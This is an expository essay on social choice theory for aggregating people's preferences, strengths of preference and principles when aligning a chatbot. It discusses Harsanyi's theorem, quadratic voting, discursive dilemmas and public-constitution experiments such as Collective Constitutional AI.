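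The Borda count would put Z first, with 25 points to Y's 24 and X's 20, and so would an idealized reward model, as it follows the Borda count. The other method uses the same rankings but makes Z the least likely choice.

Maximal lotteries also handle exact duplicates well, since adding a copy of an option doesn't change the chances of the others. Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can still change the result, however similar they are.

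Nash learning from human feedback applies the idea to training. The developer trains a preference model that takes two answers and predicts what share of people would prefer the first. Because this model doesn't give each answer a single score, its predictions can form a cycle. The developer then trains the language model against a rival that answers the same prompts, using the preference model to estimate how often people would prefer each one's answer. The goal is to find the language model that does best against its strongest possible rival. In practice, the rivals are versions of the model itself, and a penalty keeps both close to the starting model.

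For a single prompt with a fixed list of answers and no penalty, the result is a maximal lottery. Halpern and colleagues report that its worst-case welfare loss is about as small as any method using only pairwise comparisons can achieve.

The lottery has two drawbacks for a chatbot. First, when one option beats all the others, the lottery gives it all the probability. The 55 would get a full answer every time, whereas the reward-model calculation gave the other two answers a quarter of the probability between them. Second, when the lottery does split the probability between options, users can ask again. If Z is an answer that most people think the chatbot should rarely give, someone who asks ten times has a 61% chance of seeing it at least once.

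### Rankings as estimates of the sum

Ordinalists can use Pivato's work to reply to utilitarians. He assumes that comparisons of utility between people are meaningful but that nobody knows the right multipliers for putting everyone's utilities on a common scale. He shows that in a large population, rankings can still identify the option with the highest total utility.

His model makes no assumptions about how people's rankings arise. For each person, it draws utilities at random from one distribution and assigns the highest to the person's first choice, the next highest to the second, and so on. An independent random multiplier, with an average of 1, sets how strongly that person cares overall.

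Suppose the average utility of a first choice is 10, of a second choice 7 and of a third choice 0. If 40% of people rank an option first, 50% second and 10% third, its expected average utility is 4 + 3.5 + 0 = 7.5. Individuals will differ from these averages, but the differences cancel in a large population. As the population grows, the probability that a voting rule awarding 10, 7 and 0 points picks the option with the highest total utility therefore approaches 1.

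With three options and a symmetric distribution, the right points are evenly spaced, which is the Borda count. With more options, the spacing may be uneven. For seven options and a bell-shaped distribution, on a scale from −1 to 1, the second choice should get 0.56 and the third 0.26, compared with 0.67 and 0.33 under the Borda count. *Asymptotic utilitarianism in scoring rules* (Pivato, 2016) extends the result to cases where one person's utilities for different options depend on each other.

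In the chatbot example, the winner depends on how many points a second choice earns. If a first choice earns 1 point, a second s and a third 0, then F gets 55, C gets 100s and R gets 45. The Borda count sets s at 0.5 and picks F, but any value above 0.55 picks C, the option with the highest sum. On average, the participants' second choice lies 74% of the way from their worst option to their best, so 0.74 would be a sensible value, but it can't be calculated from the rankings. Pivato suggests surveying a representative sample to estimate how utilities are distributed, then using that estimate to choose the rule. This is practical, but it means asking some participants for information that a strict ordinalist would refuse to collect.

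The population also has to be large. Pivato gives a formula for an easier case, in which everyone reports accurate scores from 0 to 1 and only the multipliers are unknown. With three options and multipliers whose variance is 1, the formula gives 24,000 as the number of people needed to be 95% sure of coming within 0.1 of the best possible average. This is a cautious estimate, and fewer people may well be enough, but OpenAI's 2025 survey had about 1,000.

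### A minority that cares intensely

Pivato's model assumes that people with one ranking don't care systematically more than people with another. To see how this can fail, suppose 100 people vote on whether a chatbot should help users work out a stranger's address from a photograph. Ninety would find this handy and gain 1 unit each. The other ten are hiding from someone and would lose 20 each. The vote is 90 to 10 in favor, even though the losses total 200 and the gains total 90.

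With only two options, every scoring rule that gives a first choice more points than a second follows the majority, so changing the points can't reduce the average loss. A larger population can't reduce it either. With 9 million people on one side and 1 million on the other, the average loss is still 1.1 units per person.

The majority is still right when strong feeling is equally common on both sides. If a tenth of the people in each group have 20 units at stake and the rest have 1, the average stake is 2.9 in both groups, and the gains of 261 exceed the losses of 29. The problem in the first case is that the people with the most at stake all want the same thing, and for the same reason that they have so much at stake.

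A minority of 10% has to care more than nine times as much per person as the majority before the vote picks the option with the lower total utility. A minority of 45% has to care only 1.23 times as much, so close votes are the least reliable guide to total utility.

Pivato's proofs assume that voters are independent of one another, and he acknowledges that real voters aren't. He says the results still hold if the correlations are weak, but they are strong in a group with a shared reason for fear.

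More generally, he says that a majority vote between two options picks the one with the larger sum whenever the median and the mean of people's gains have the same sign. The signs very likely match in a large population whose utilities follow a bell curve. They differ in the address case, where the median is a gain of 1 and the mean is a loss of 1.1.

Elections may partly correct for this because voting takes effort. *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* (Krishna and Morgan, 2012) shows that when voting is voluntary and takes effort, turnout adjusts so that majority rule picks the utilitarian option in large elections. If 2% of the 90 and 40% of the ten turned out, for example, the ten would win by about four votes to two. The ballots would still record only rankings, but people's decisions to vote would give information about how strongly they felt.

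A developer who recruits and pays a representative panel removes this correction, because people who barely care answer along with everyone else. An open consultation like Microsoft's keeps it, but taking part is easier for people with more free time, so turnout would partly reflect how much free time people have.

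## The case for admitting comparable strengths of preference

The vote on helping users find a stranger's address was 90 to 10, and it would have been the same if the ten had merely found the feature tasteless. A rule that uses only rankings can't distinguish mild dislike from serious harm, which is the main reason to ask people how much they care.

Pearce (2021) gives a starker case in *Individual and Social Welfare*. Someone has to choose between x and y for five kindergarten children. Four prefer x, so x looks better. A messenger then reports that each of the four would get 1,001 toys under x and 1,000 under y, while the fifth has a fatal illness that only y would cure. No child's ranking has changed, but almost anyone would now choose y.

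Pearce concedes that the messenger has described the options rather than the preferences, so he offers another version. The four children say they guess x would be better and ask to go back to playing. The fifth says x would put her in a crisis she would probably never recover from. Pearce is less certain about this version but leans toward y. Both versions have only two options, so Arrow's independence condition has no effect and dropping it wouldn't help.

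The same problem arises in reward learning. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare fixing an obvious spelling mistake in an answer with correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone prefers the better version both times. If 99% do in each case, the Bradley–Terry formula gives both improvements the same reward gap, about 4.6.

### Harsanyi's theorem

These examples show that people want to compare strengths of preference, but they don't show that adding them up is the right way to use them. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi used assumptions about risk to argue for adding them up.

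His theorem uses von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which come from a person's preferences between gambles. Suppose one of the 55 participants who want a full answer (F) finds the cautious answer (C) as good as an 80% chance of F and a 20% chance of a refusal (R). Then C lies 80% of the way from R to F on that person's scale. In expected utility theory, anyone whose preferences between gambles meet certain consistency conditions has such a scale, and only its zero and unit are arbitrary.

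Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the assumptions as follows:

- Each person's ranking of gambles obeys expected utility theory.
- The collective ranking of gambles obeys it too.
- If everyone finds gamble A at least as good as gamble B, the collective ranking puts A at least as high. If someone also finds A strictly better, it puts A higher.

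It follows that the collective ranking orders the options by a weighted sum of people's utilities,

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ, with every weight positive.

To see why, take two people and three options. P gives them utilities of 1 and 0, Q gives them 0 and 1, and S gives each of them ½. Tossing a coin between P and Q gives each person an expected utility of ½, so both are indifferent between the toss and S. The third assumption then requires the collective ranking to be indifferent as well. The second makes the toss worth the average of P and Q, so S must also be worth that average. The same argument applies to every mixture of options, so the collective value has no curvature as a function of people's utilities, which makes it a weighted sum plus a constant. The worst-off rule fails because it gives S a value of ½ but P and Q values of 0, which average to 0.

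An egalitarian will object that S is better than the toss, which always leaves one person with nothing. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to applying expected utility theory to the collective ranking. If P and Q are equally good, the theory implies that the toss is no better than choosing P, although only the toss gives both people a chance. Anyone convinced by these objections can reject the theorem's conclusion.

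Small departures from the assumptions matter less. According to *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025), a collective ranking that violates unanimous preferences only slightly is still close to a weighted sum. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) use Harsanyi's theorem to justify combining people's preferences about an AI system only by weighted sums.

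### The objection by Sen and Weymark

Harsanyi took his theorem to justify utilitarianism. Sen replied that the theorem adds up utilities derived from gambles, whereas utilitarians add up well-being. John Weymark later formalized this objection.

Suppose that everyone's utility for gambles is the square root of their well-being. One option gives two people well-being of 100 and 0, and another gives each of them 36. Total well-being is 100 under the unequal option and 72 under the equal one, so a utilitarian chooses the unequal one. But the utilities for gambles add up to 10 and 12, so Harsanyi's sum is higher for the equal one. The theorem therefore doesn't lead to utilitarianism unless utility for gambles matches well-being.

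Sen's objection did not persuade Harsanyi, who thought Sen had accepted the sum and was merely refusing to call its parts welfare. He called this a "cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves defends Harsanyi on different grounds, arguing that "well-being", as the early utilitarians used the word, had no exact scale. There was therefore no definite quantity for Harsanyi to get wrong, and she considers gambles a legitimate way to make the term precise.

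That may settle what "utilitarianism" means, but the developer still has a practical problem. If two participants care equally about an accurate answer but one of them dislikes taking risks, they would choose differently between gambles, and so their measured utilities would differ.

Greaves also accepts the complaint that the theorem doesn't determine the weights. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) makes the same point about a later version, which can't guarantee equal weights unless the size of each person's utility numbers already means something. In the chatbot example, Harsanyi's theorem allows either C or R to win, depending on how much weight the 45 people who want a refusal get. A developer who accepts all the theorem's assumptions has a reason to add utilities but still needs a way to weigh one person's utility against another's.

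### Extended sympathy

Harsanyi thought people could estimate the exchange rate by imagining themselves in someone else's position with that person's tastes. Arrow came to take these judgments of "extended sympathy" seriously. Harsanyi's *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008) begins with the example of choosing which friend to give a spare concert ticket. Most of us would want to know who would enjoy the concert most, so we already try to compare the strength of different people's preferences.

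If everyone had the same tastes, you could judge a friend's enjoyment by your own. Harsanyi extends this to people with different tastes by supposing that genes, education and experience explain the differences. A person's utility is then V(s, c), where s is their situation and c lists the characteristics that shape their tastes. The same V applies to everyone, because c contains whatever makes people different. A judge with a good estimate of V could compare the utility of a person in hiding whose address a stranger finds with that of a curious user whose request the chatbot refuses.

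Two such comparisons are enough to fix an exchange rate. Treat the two groups' utilities as private scales, and suppose a judge decides that

- one of the 45 who gets R, at 60, is as well off as one of the 55 who gets C, at 90, and
- one of the 45 who gets F, at 0, is as well off as one of the 55 who gets R, at 50.

Then 60 units on the 45-person group's scale equal 40 on the 55-person group's, so one unit on the smaller group's scale equals two-thirds of a unit on the larger group's. The sums become 5,500 for F, 6,150 for C and 4,550 for R.

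Harsanyi admits that nobody knows V and that judges will make significant errors, especially about people from very different cultures. For example, he doubts he could ever tell whether admirers of an esoteric kind of abstract art really enjoyed it or were deceiving themselves. He considers such cases rare, but they may be more common for a chatbot with users all over the world. If judges disagree about V, the developer gets a different exchange rate from each of them.

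*Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2010) gives a reason not to dismiss the method altogether. People regularly compare different versions of themselves. They remember enjoying the piano less as teenagers, and they save money because they expect to need it more later. Since personalities change over a lifetime, these are comparisons between somewhat different minds. This argument supports rough comparisons between similar people better than it supports exact comparisons between strangers.

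### A range of exchange rates

Rough comparisons are enough for Sen's partial comparability, which ranks two options when every exchange rate in an agreed range gives the same order.

In the address case, each of the 90 gains 1 unit and each of the ten loses 20. If one of the minority's units is worth k of the majority's, the gains total 90 and the losses 200k, so the feature does more harm than good whenever k is above 0.45. Someone who is confident only that k lies between 0.5 and 2 can therefore reject the feature, because the losses are at least 100. With a range from 0.25 to 4, the losses could be between 50 and 800, and the two options would remain unranked.

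The width of the range determines how many pairs of options the developer can rank. If it contains a single rate, the result is the full utilitarian ranking. If it contains every positive rate, one option ranks above another only when it leaves somebody better off and nobody worse off. Pivato thinks that many public decisions, such as quarantining a few people to protect millions from a deadly plague, need only low precision. The method helps much less when the totals are close, as with F and R in the chatbot example. Somebody has to choose the range, though participants can dispute a stated range more easily than an unstated assumption in an average.

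### Rating scales and equal ranges

Developers who want a complete ranking usually use a formula to fix one exchange rate between people's preferences. The simplest formula averages people's scores, which assumes that a point means the same to everyone. But people use rating scales differently. One participant may reserve 9 and 10 for near perfection, while another never goes below 6. *Efficient Allocation with Ordinal Preference Intensities* (Gerasimou, 2026) cites voting experiments by Antoinette Baujard and colleagues in which the choice of numerical scale affected the result.

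One remedy is to rescale everyone's scores to the same range, as in the discussion of equal votes. Here, each person's worst option gets 0 and their best gets 100. Someone who used only the top half of the scale then has as much influence as someone who used all of it. In the chatbot example, the totals become 5,500 for F, 7,400 for C and 4,500 for R.

Giving everyone an equal range assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake between their best and worst options, which favors people who hardly care. In the address case there are only two options, so everyone gives 100 to one and 0 to the other, and the feature wins by 9,000 to 1,000. With two options, a method meant to record strength of preference is equivalent to a majority vote.

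Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, suggest avoiding this by letting unavailable options set the range. They add four imaginary options to Pearce's case, and a different healthy child dies in each. Each child's range now runs from dying to having 1,001 toys. If the best option counts as 1 for each child and one toy is worth a thousandth of the range, y scores about 5 in total and x about 4.

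Peitler and Schlag also fill the gap that Harsanyi left. They start from his theorem, require the rule to treat people alike, and relax Arrow's limits on how other options may affect the result, but only as far as necessary. The only possible weighting then gives everyone's scores the same range. Depending on which limit they relax, that range is set over either the available options or everything possible in that setting. A developer who uses everything possible has to decide which outcomes to include. The list would need to include being found by a stalker to protect the ten, but adding an outcome that only one group dreads would push that group's other scores closer together.

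### Equal variance

Another formula divides each person's scores by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores are spread. In the chatbot example, the standard deviation is about 21.6 for each of the 55 people and 24.9 for each of the 45. A unit from one of the 45 then counts 0.87 times as much as a unit from one of the 55, compared with 0.83 under equal ranges. C wins again.

The two methods differ more when there are many options. Suppose there are ten answers, and one participant likes a single answer and is indifferent among the rest, while another likes five and dislikes five. Equal ranges give both participants the same gap between best and worst. Equal variance gives the first a gap of 3.3 and the second a gap of 2, so it favors people who set only a few answers apart from the rest.

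The scores also depend on what each person sees. If a rater sees only minor wording changes, their ratings will have a small standard deviation, and dividing by it could make a clumsy phrase count as much as another rater's dangerous medical error. Giving everyone the same prompts would avoid this.

Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 judgments from five raters and divided each rater's values by that rater's standard deviation. The adjusted values form a smooth distribution with a single peak, which they take as a sign that differences between raters aren't causing trouble. This is weak evidence, because the division gives every rater's values the same spread, whatever the rater meant by them. They defend the division by noting that multiplying all rewards by a constant changes nothing. That is true for their purpose of estimating one developer's preferences. But when participants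 want different things, dividing each person's scores by a different number determines how much each person counts.

### Willingness to pay

For that dataset, Whitfill and Slocum asked raters how much they would pay to replace one answer with another. Money is a familiar unit, and $5 is five times $1, whereas five stars need not be five times as good as one. Two pairs that would each count as one win in a comparison had values of 6.34 and 0.13. In the first, the worse response was only an error message. In the second, both responses were accurate but one was more formal and informative.

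Whitfill and Slocum assume that every extra dollar is worth the same to a given person. Adding the amounts across people also requires assuming that a dollar is worth the same to everyone, regardless of wealth. Suppose that each of the 90 in the address case would pay $1 for their 1 unit. The ten have less money, so a dollar matters three times as much to them, and each would pay only $6.67 to avoid losing 20 units. The feature wins by $90 to $67, even though the ten together lose more than twice as much well-being as the 90 gain.

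Asking about hypothetical payments doesn't remove this bias, since people with little money still tend to name smaller sums. Dividing each person's sums by their standard deviation removes it, but then a dollar no longer means the same thing for everyone. The developer can instead give everyone the same budget of artificial money.

### Vote budgets and quadratic voting

With a vote budget, each participant gets, say, 100 credits to divide among several questions. If each credit counts as one vote, the best strategy is usually to put them all on one question. Someone who cares 1.5 times as much about one question as another gains more from each vote on the first, provided a vote is equally likely to change either result. Their preference on the second question then goes unrecorded.

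Quadratic voting, which the economist Glen Weyl developed, makes each additional vote on a question more expensive:

cost of v votes = v² credits.

One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. After v votes, the next one costs 2v + 1 credits, so its price rises roughly in line with the number already bought. People who buy votes until the next one isn't worth its price end up with votes in proportion to how much they care. The participant with stakes of 3 and 2 would cast about 8.3 and 5.5 votes, using all 100 credits.

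Weyl's original version sold votes for money, so the wealth objection applied to it. Equal credits avoid that objection but assume that everyone has the same total stake in the ballot. Specifically, the calculation scales each person's stakes until their squares add up to the same total, which is close to equal variance. This works well for people who care about one or two questions on the ballot, but people whose strongest concern isn't on it have to spend their credits on matters they care less about.

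Quadratic voting can give an intense minority only limited protection. The ten people in hiding can cast at most ten votes each, or 100 together. They win only if the other 90 cast fewer than 1.11 votes each on average, and casting that many takes only about 1.2 credits. The ten therefore depend on the majority much preferring to use its credits on other questions.

### Ranking differences without measuring them

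Gerasimou proposes asking participants to compare the strengths of their preferences, for example whether they prefer a to b more than they prefer c to d. This gives more information than a ranking because it shows which improvements matter more to each person, but nobody has to say by how much.

In Gerasimou's example, football fans each get a ticket to a different World Cup match. A richer fan values three of the matches at $2,000, $1,500 and $800, and another fan values them at $100, $40 and $20. Both want the first match most. The richer fan would pay $500 to move up from the second match to the first, and the other fan only $60, so adding the amounts gives the richer fan the first match. Gerasimou gives it to the other fan, because for that fan moving from the second match to the first is a bigger improvement than moving from the third to the second, while for the richer fan it is a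 smaller one.

Gerasimou's method assumes that an improvement matters more to the person who places it higher in their own list of improvements. This removes the influence of wealth, but people who care little about everything still have an improvement at the top of their list. With two options there is only one improvement to rank, so the method can't help the ten people in hiding. He also designed it for giving each person a separate item, whereas a chatbot's behavior is the same for all participants. He proves that, even for separate items, a best allocation by his standard always exists with three people and three items, but not with more.

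The same questions could still help a developer who uses equal ranges. In the chatbot example, all 100 participants would say that the step from their worst answer up to C is bigger than the step from C up to their favorite. Each therefore gives C more than 50 points out of 100, for a total above 5,000. F has 5,500, so the developer can't yet tell which wins. The developer could then ask whether participants would rather have C for certain or a gamble with a 60% chance of their favorite and a 40% chance of their worst answer. All of them would choose C, which puts its total above 6,000 and ahead of F.

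## The case for admitting reasons and principles

Someone who would pay $5 to replace an answer has shown how bad they think it is, but not what is wrong with it. The developer needs to know their reason once users ask for something no participant judged. Suppose two participants, Nora and Omar, both want a chatbot to refuse to write a poem mocking a serving politician. Nora objects to ridiculing real people, and Omar objects to a chatbot taking sides in politics. They may feel equally strongly about this request, but they disagree about others.

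| Request | Mocks a real person | Takes a political side | Nora | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem mocking a politician | Yes | Yes | Refuse | Refuse |
| Poem mocking a former colleague | Yes | No | Refuse | Write it |
| Essay arguing for lower taxes | No | Yes | Write it | Refuse |

More comparisons would reveal the difference, but only if somebody thought to ask about the right requests. Ten yes-or-no features like these combine into 1,024 kinds of request. A one-sentence reason based on one feature gives some guidance on every request that shares it.

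### How reasons determine preferences

Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, derive a person's preferences from the properties that motivate that person and a "weighing relation" that ranks combinations of those properties. Let M be the set of motivating properties and M(x) the ones that option x has. Then

the person prefers x to y exactly when M(x) ranks above M(y).

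Nora's set of reasons contains "does what the user asked" and "mocks a real person". Writing the politician poem has both properties, and she ranks that below refusing, which has neither. Writing the tax essay has only the first property, and she ranks that above refusing. If Omar persuades her that political neutrality also matters, she adds it to her set and may change her mind about the essay, even though she weighs her old reasons as before.

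In a 2016 article, Dietrich and List point out that properties can recombine in new ways, so knowing which ones motivate people helps predict their choices in situations nobody has observed. The relevant properties can also depend on the context. For example, the same joke might be welcome in a casual chat and unwelcome in a letter of condolence.

A developer could try to infer people's reasons from their choices instead of asking. In *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), a language model reads pairs of responses along with people's choices and suggests principles that would explain them. The method then removes near-duplicates and keeps the principles that best reproduce the choices. But different reasons can lead to the same choices. In an example from the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, coffee always comes in red cups and tea in blue ones, so someone who chooses coffee for its taste makes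 the same choices as someone who likes red. Similarly, if the more accurate answers in a dataset are also longer, the developer can't tell from the choices which quality people wanted.

### Norms for an AI system's role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences are the wrong foundation for alignment. People construct their preferences from values and reasons, so a recorded preference leaves out much of what produced it. Some of those values may have no common scale, yet a reward model has to give each output a single number. Expected utility theory requires preferences to be consistent but doesn't specify which ones are acceptable.

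Critics also object that developers confuse people's judgments about norms with their preferences. A rater who picks the less harmful of two responses is applying a norm, but developers treat the choice as what the rater wants overall. Someone might enjoy a chatbot that swears and still think that a bank's customer service chatbot shouldn't swear.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, such as being a good general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on those standards. People who want different things can often agree on what a role requires. For example, a patient who wants antibiotics may accept that a pharmacist has to ask for a prescription. Different systems could also have different standards, so people wouldn't need to agree on one set for every use.

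It is hard to decide what to do when the negotiation fails. If everyone has to consent, any one person can block a change and keep the developer's existing policy in place. If a majority is enough, people are voting again, but on norms. Agreement seems more likely for a tax-filing assistant than for a general-purpose chatbot, because people disagree about what the chatbot is for.

### When majorities accept the reasons but reject the conclusion

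Voting on norms has the added difficulty of keeping the results consistent with each other. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes constitutional AI as a move from combining preferences to judgment aggregation, which combines people's yes-or-no judgments on logically connected statements into one consistent set.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to pick a common door lock. Three participants agree that the chatbot should comply if and only if most people who ask have a good reason and the answer would add little to what burglars already know.

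| | Most have a good reason | Adds little for burglars | Comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Tess | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each participant is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions for complying and still votes to refuse. This is called a discursive dilemma.

List and the philosopher Philip Pettit showed in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that the problem isn't limited to majority voting. Suppose two or more people judge two independent statements, the claim that both are true, and the negations of all three. No rule for combining their judgments meets all of these conditions:

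- It works for any judgments that are complete and consistent for each person.
- The group's judgments are also complete and consistent.
- Everyone's judgments count equally.
- The group's judgment on a statement depends only on people's judgments on that statement, and in the same way for every statement. List and Pettit call this systematicity.

The example proves the three-person case. Two people accept "most have a good reason", two accept "it adds little", and two accept "the two conditions don't both hold". A rule that treats people alike and statements alike must therefore accept all three statements or reject all three. Accepting all three is a contradiction. So is rejecting all three, because that means holding that both conditions are true and that each one is false.

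Larger groups have the same problem. If 50 of 101 people accept both conditions, one accepts only the first, one accepts only the second, and 49 accept neither, then 51 people accept each condition but 51 oppose complying.

One way to avoid inconsistency is to give up completeness and have the group accept a statement only if more than two-thirds of people do. For the group to accept all three statements, fewer than a third of people could reject each one, so at least one person would have to accept all three, which no consistent person does. But the group would often have no judgment, even though the chatbot has to do something.

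Another option is to give up systematicity and treat the conditions differently from the conclusion. The developer can decide by premises, holding a vote on each condition and working out what follows, or by conclusion, holding a vote only on whether to comply. The chatbot complies under the first procedure and refuses under the second.

If the conditions are factual, the two methods also differ in accuracy. Suppose both conditions are true and each participant has a 70% chance of being right about each one, independently of the others. Three people voting on each premise get both right about 61% of the time. If they vote on the conclusion instead, each person votes to comply only if they accept both conditions. The chance of that is 49%, so the majority is right about 48.5% of the time. With 1,001 people, the premise method is almost certain to give the right answer, while the conclusion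 method does so only about 26% of the time. When just one condition is true, three people do slightly better by voting on the conclusion, at 89% against 83%, because that method makes refusal more likely.

Deciding by premises also gives the developer a consistent set of reasons to apply to later requests. But the chatbot complies even though two of the three participants wanted it to refuse. The result also depends on which statements the developer treats as premises, and Ben could get the refusal he wants by pretending to reject the first condition.

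### A public vote on principles

The first large experiment in training a model on principles written by the public took place in 2023. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. Participants chose "agree", "disagree" or "pass" for each proposal and had to vote on at least 30 before adding their own. They submitted 1,127 proposals and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant proposals, which left 275.

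Software then sorted the participants into two opinion groups, A and B, according to how they had voted, and gave each statement a score:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees).

Multiplying the shares protects the smaller group. If everyone in the larger group agrees with a statement but only half of the smaller group does, the score is 0.5. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in the constitution Anthropic was then using. This put the cutoff at 0.723, so every statement they kept had the support of at least 72% of each group.

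The researchers reworded these statements as instructions and trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version emphasized impartiality and accessibility more, and tended to describe what the model should do instead of what to avoid. The two models did equally well on language and math tests, and the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test.

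The public's model answered political survey questions slightly less like Americans do, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. This fits Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' distinction between preferences and norms, since people who hold political opinions may still want a chatbot to keep out of politics.

The experiment didn't directly measure whether the model followed its constitution. It also treated each principle separately and left the model to resolve conflicts between them. A high cutoff makes outright contradictions less likely, for much the same reason as the two-thirds rule, but popular principles can still conflict in practice. For example, nearly everyone might support both "be honest" and "be kind", but the two can favor different answers when someone asks for an opinion on their bad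 novel.

Bachmann and colleagues object that the method has no formal guarantees. They suggest choosing a constitution by multi-winner voting, the kind used to elect committees, with values as the candidates and the winning set as the constitution. Some multi-winner rules guarantee proportional representation. Under such a rule, the smaller opinion group, with about 35% of the participants, could have chosen about a third of the principles. That would give a minority more influence, but it would also bring in principles that most people reject, and someone would have to decide which principles take priority.

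### Connecting reasons to particular cases

In *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) asked participants for values that apply in particular situations. A language model interviewed each participant about how a chatbot should respond to a difficult prompt, such as a request for advice about abortion, and summarized the participant's value as a list of things to pay attention to when making the choice. Participants then judged, for pairs of values, whether someone who moved from one to the other in that situation would become wiser. The results form a "moral graph", in which arrows point toward the values judged wiser.

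They tried this with 500 Americans and three divisive prompts. About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if it didn't rank their own value as the wisest. Values that came from relevant experience, such as having sought advice about an abortion, often ranked highest. These results show that participants accepted the process, but not that a model trained on the graph would behave as they wanted.

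OpenAI's 2025 survey started from cases and worked toward rules. Participants could explain their rankings of responses in their native language. The researchers concentrated on cases where these rankings differed most from those of a model applying the Model Spec. They then used the explanations in two ways:

- A reasoning model proposed changes to the Spec and kept those that brought the Spec-based rankings closer to people's own.
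- A researcher proposed a change, and a model checked whether the explanations supported it, contradicted it or didn't address it.

The largest disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that participants judged each prompt in isolation. Someone could favor letting a chatbot write erotica without having thought about children's safety.

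*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026), a follow-up, tested how well people's stated criteria predict their choices. It used the ready-made and participant-written criteria from the same survey, which participants had rated from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). After cleaning, there were about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, and some criteria conflicted. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to include relevant Islamic context.

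Hitzig and colleagues then had 982 people rank new responses to 140 of the prompts. When two responses had different scores on the criteria, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The scores predicted the participants' combined ranking better, ordering about 75% of pairs correctly. A shorter list of at most four compatible criteria per prompt did about as well as the full list.

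So stated criteria do carry over to new responses, though modestly. But the study reused the same prompts, so it doesn't show whether reasons carry over to requests that nobody was asked about. The main argument for collecting reasons is that they do.

### Principles as voters

Conitzer and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a system could treat principles as the voters. Participants would rank responses and justify each ranking by saying how well the responses satisfied each principle on a fixed list. The system would learn to rate responses on each principle separately and to combine the ratings. A developer could then see which principles a response had rated well on and how much each principle had counted.

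Arrow's theorem applies to principles that rank options just as it does to people. Suppose helpfulness ranks a full answer first, then a cautious answer, then a refusal. Safety ranks the cautious answer first, then the refusal, then the full answer. Brevity ranks the refusal first, then the full answer, then the cautious answer, which is longer because of its warnings. Two principles favor the full answer over the cautious one, two favor the cautious answer over the refusal, and two favor the refusal over the full answer, so the majorities form a cycle. Ratings on a common scale avoid this, but someone has to decide how much brevity is worth a given amount of safety. In this proposal, the system would learn that trade-off from participants' rankings.

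In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) had language models infer up to 30 principles from people's choices in three datasets, then used the principles to predict other choices. One method counted each principle as a vote for a response and went with the majority. In the other, a language model read the whole list and chose a response.

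The two methods picked the same response only 73% of the time, although they used the same principles. A list of principles therefore does not settle which response to pick, and whoever applies it has a large influence on the result. Different models also interpreted the principles differently. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed on which response it favored 73% of the time, compared with about 81% within a single model.

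Improving the principles narrowed the gap between the two methods. Before Clifford and colleagues removed weak principles and rewrote vague ones, the majority vote correctly predicted 61% of people's choices and the language model 65%. Afterward, the figures were 65% and 66%, and the two methods agreed 78% of the time. The researchers inferred these principles instead of asking people for them, but principles people write themselves would also need a method for combining them.

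### Stated reasons may be rationalizations

People may not know why they made a judgment. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, gave participants a paper survey of moral opinions, then used a magic trick to reverse the meaning of two statements they had answered. When participants reread the survey, 69% missed at least one change, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had marked moments earlier.

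A developer who relies on such reasons might apply a principle that never influenced the original judgment. One remedy is to ask about another case. If Nora says she objects to ridiculing real people, the developer can ask about the poem mocking a former colleague. If she doesn't object to it, her stated reason was incomplete or wrong.

A reason can be useful guidance even if it doesn't explain the original judgment. Nora may have reacted to the poem's crude tone and only afterward thought of the principle about real people. If she still accepts the principle after seeing what it implies in other cases, the developer has good grounds to use it. The objection is more serious for reasons that people write once and never revisit, as in OpenAI's survey.

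### Articulate participants may gain influence

Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that participants differ in how well they can express what they want. Their scoring method shows how this can translate into influence. With the full list of criteria, each criterion counts in proportion to

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4).

When a participant added a criterion, only that participant rated it. If they gave it a 10, its weight was 10 × 1 = 10. A ready-made criterion that 16 people rated 5 on average had the same weight, 5 × 2 = 10. So one person who wrote a clear criterion could affect the score as much as 16 people who rated a ready-made one. This mattered less for comparing models, which is how the scores were used, than it would if a developer trained a model on them.

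Collective Constitutional AI limited this advantage by having other participants vote on each statement. Good writers could still influence what people voted on, but they had no extra votes. A fixed list of reasons, as in the proposal to treat principles as voters, doesn't require participants to write anything, but it limits them to reasons already on the list.

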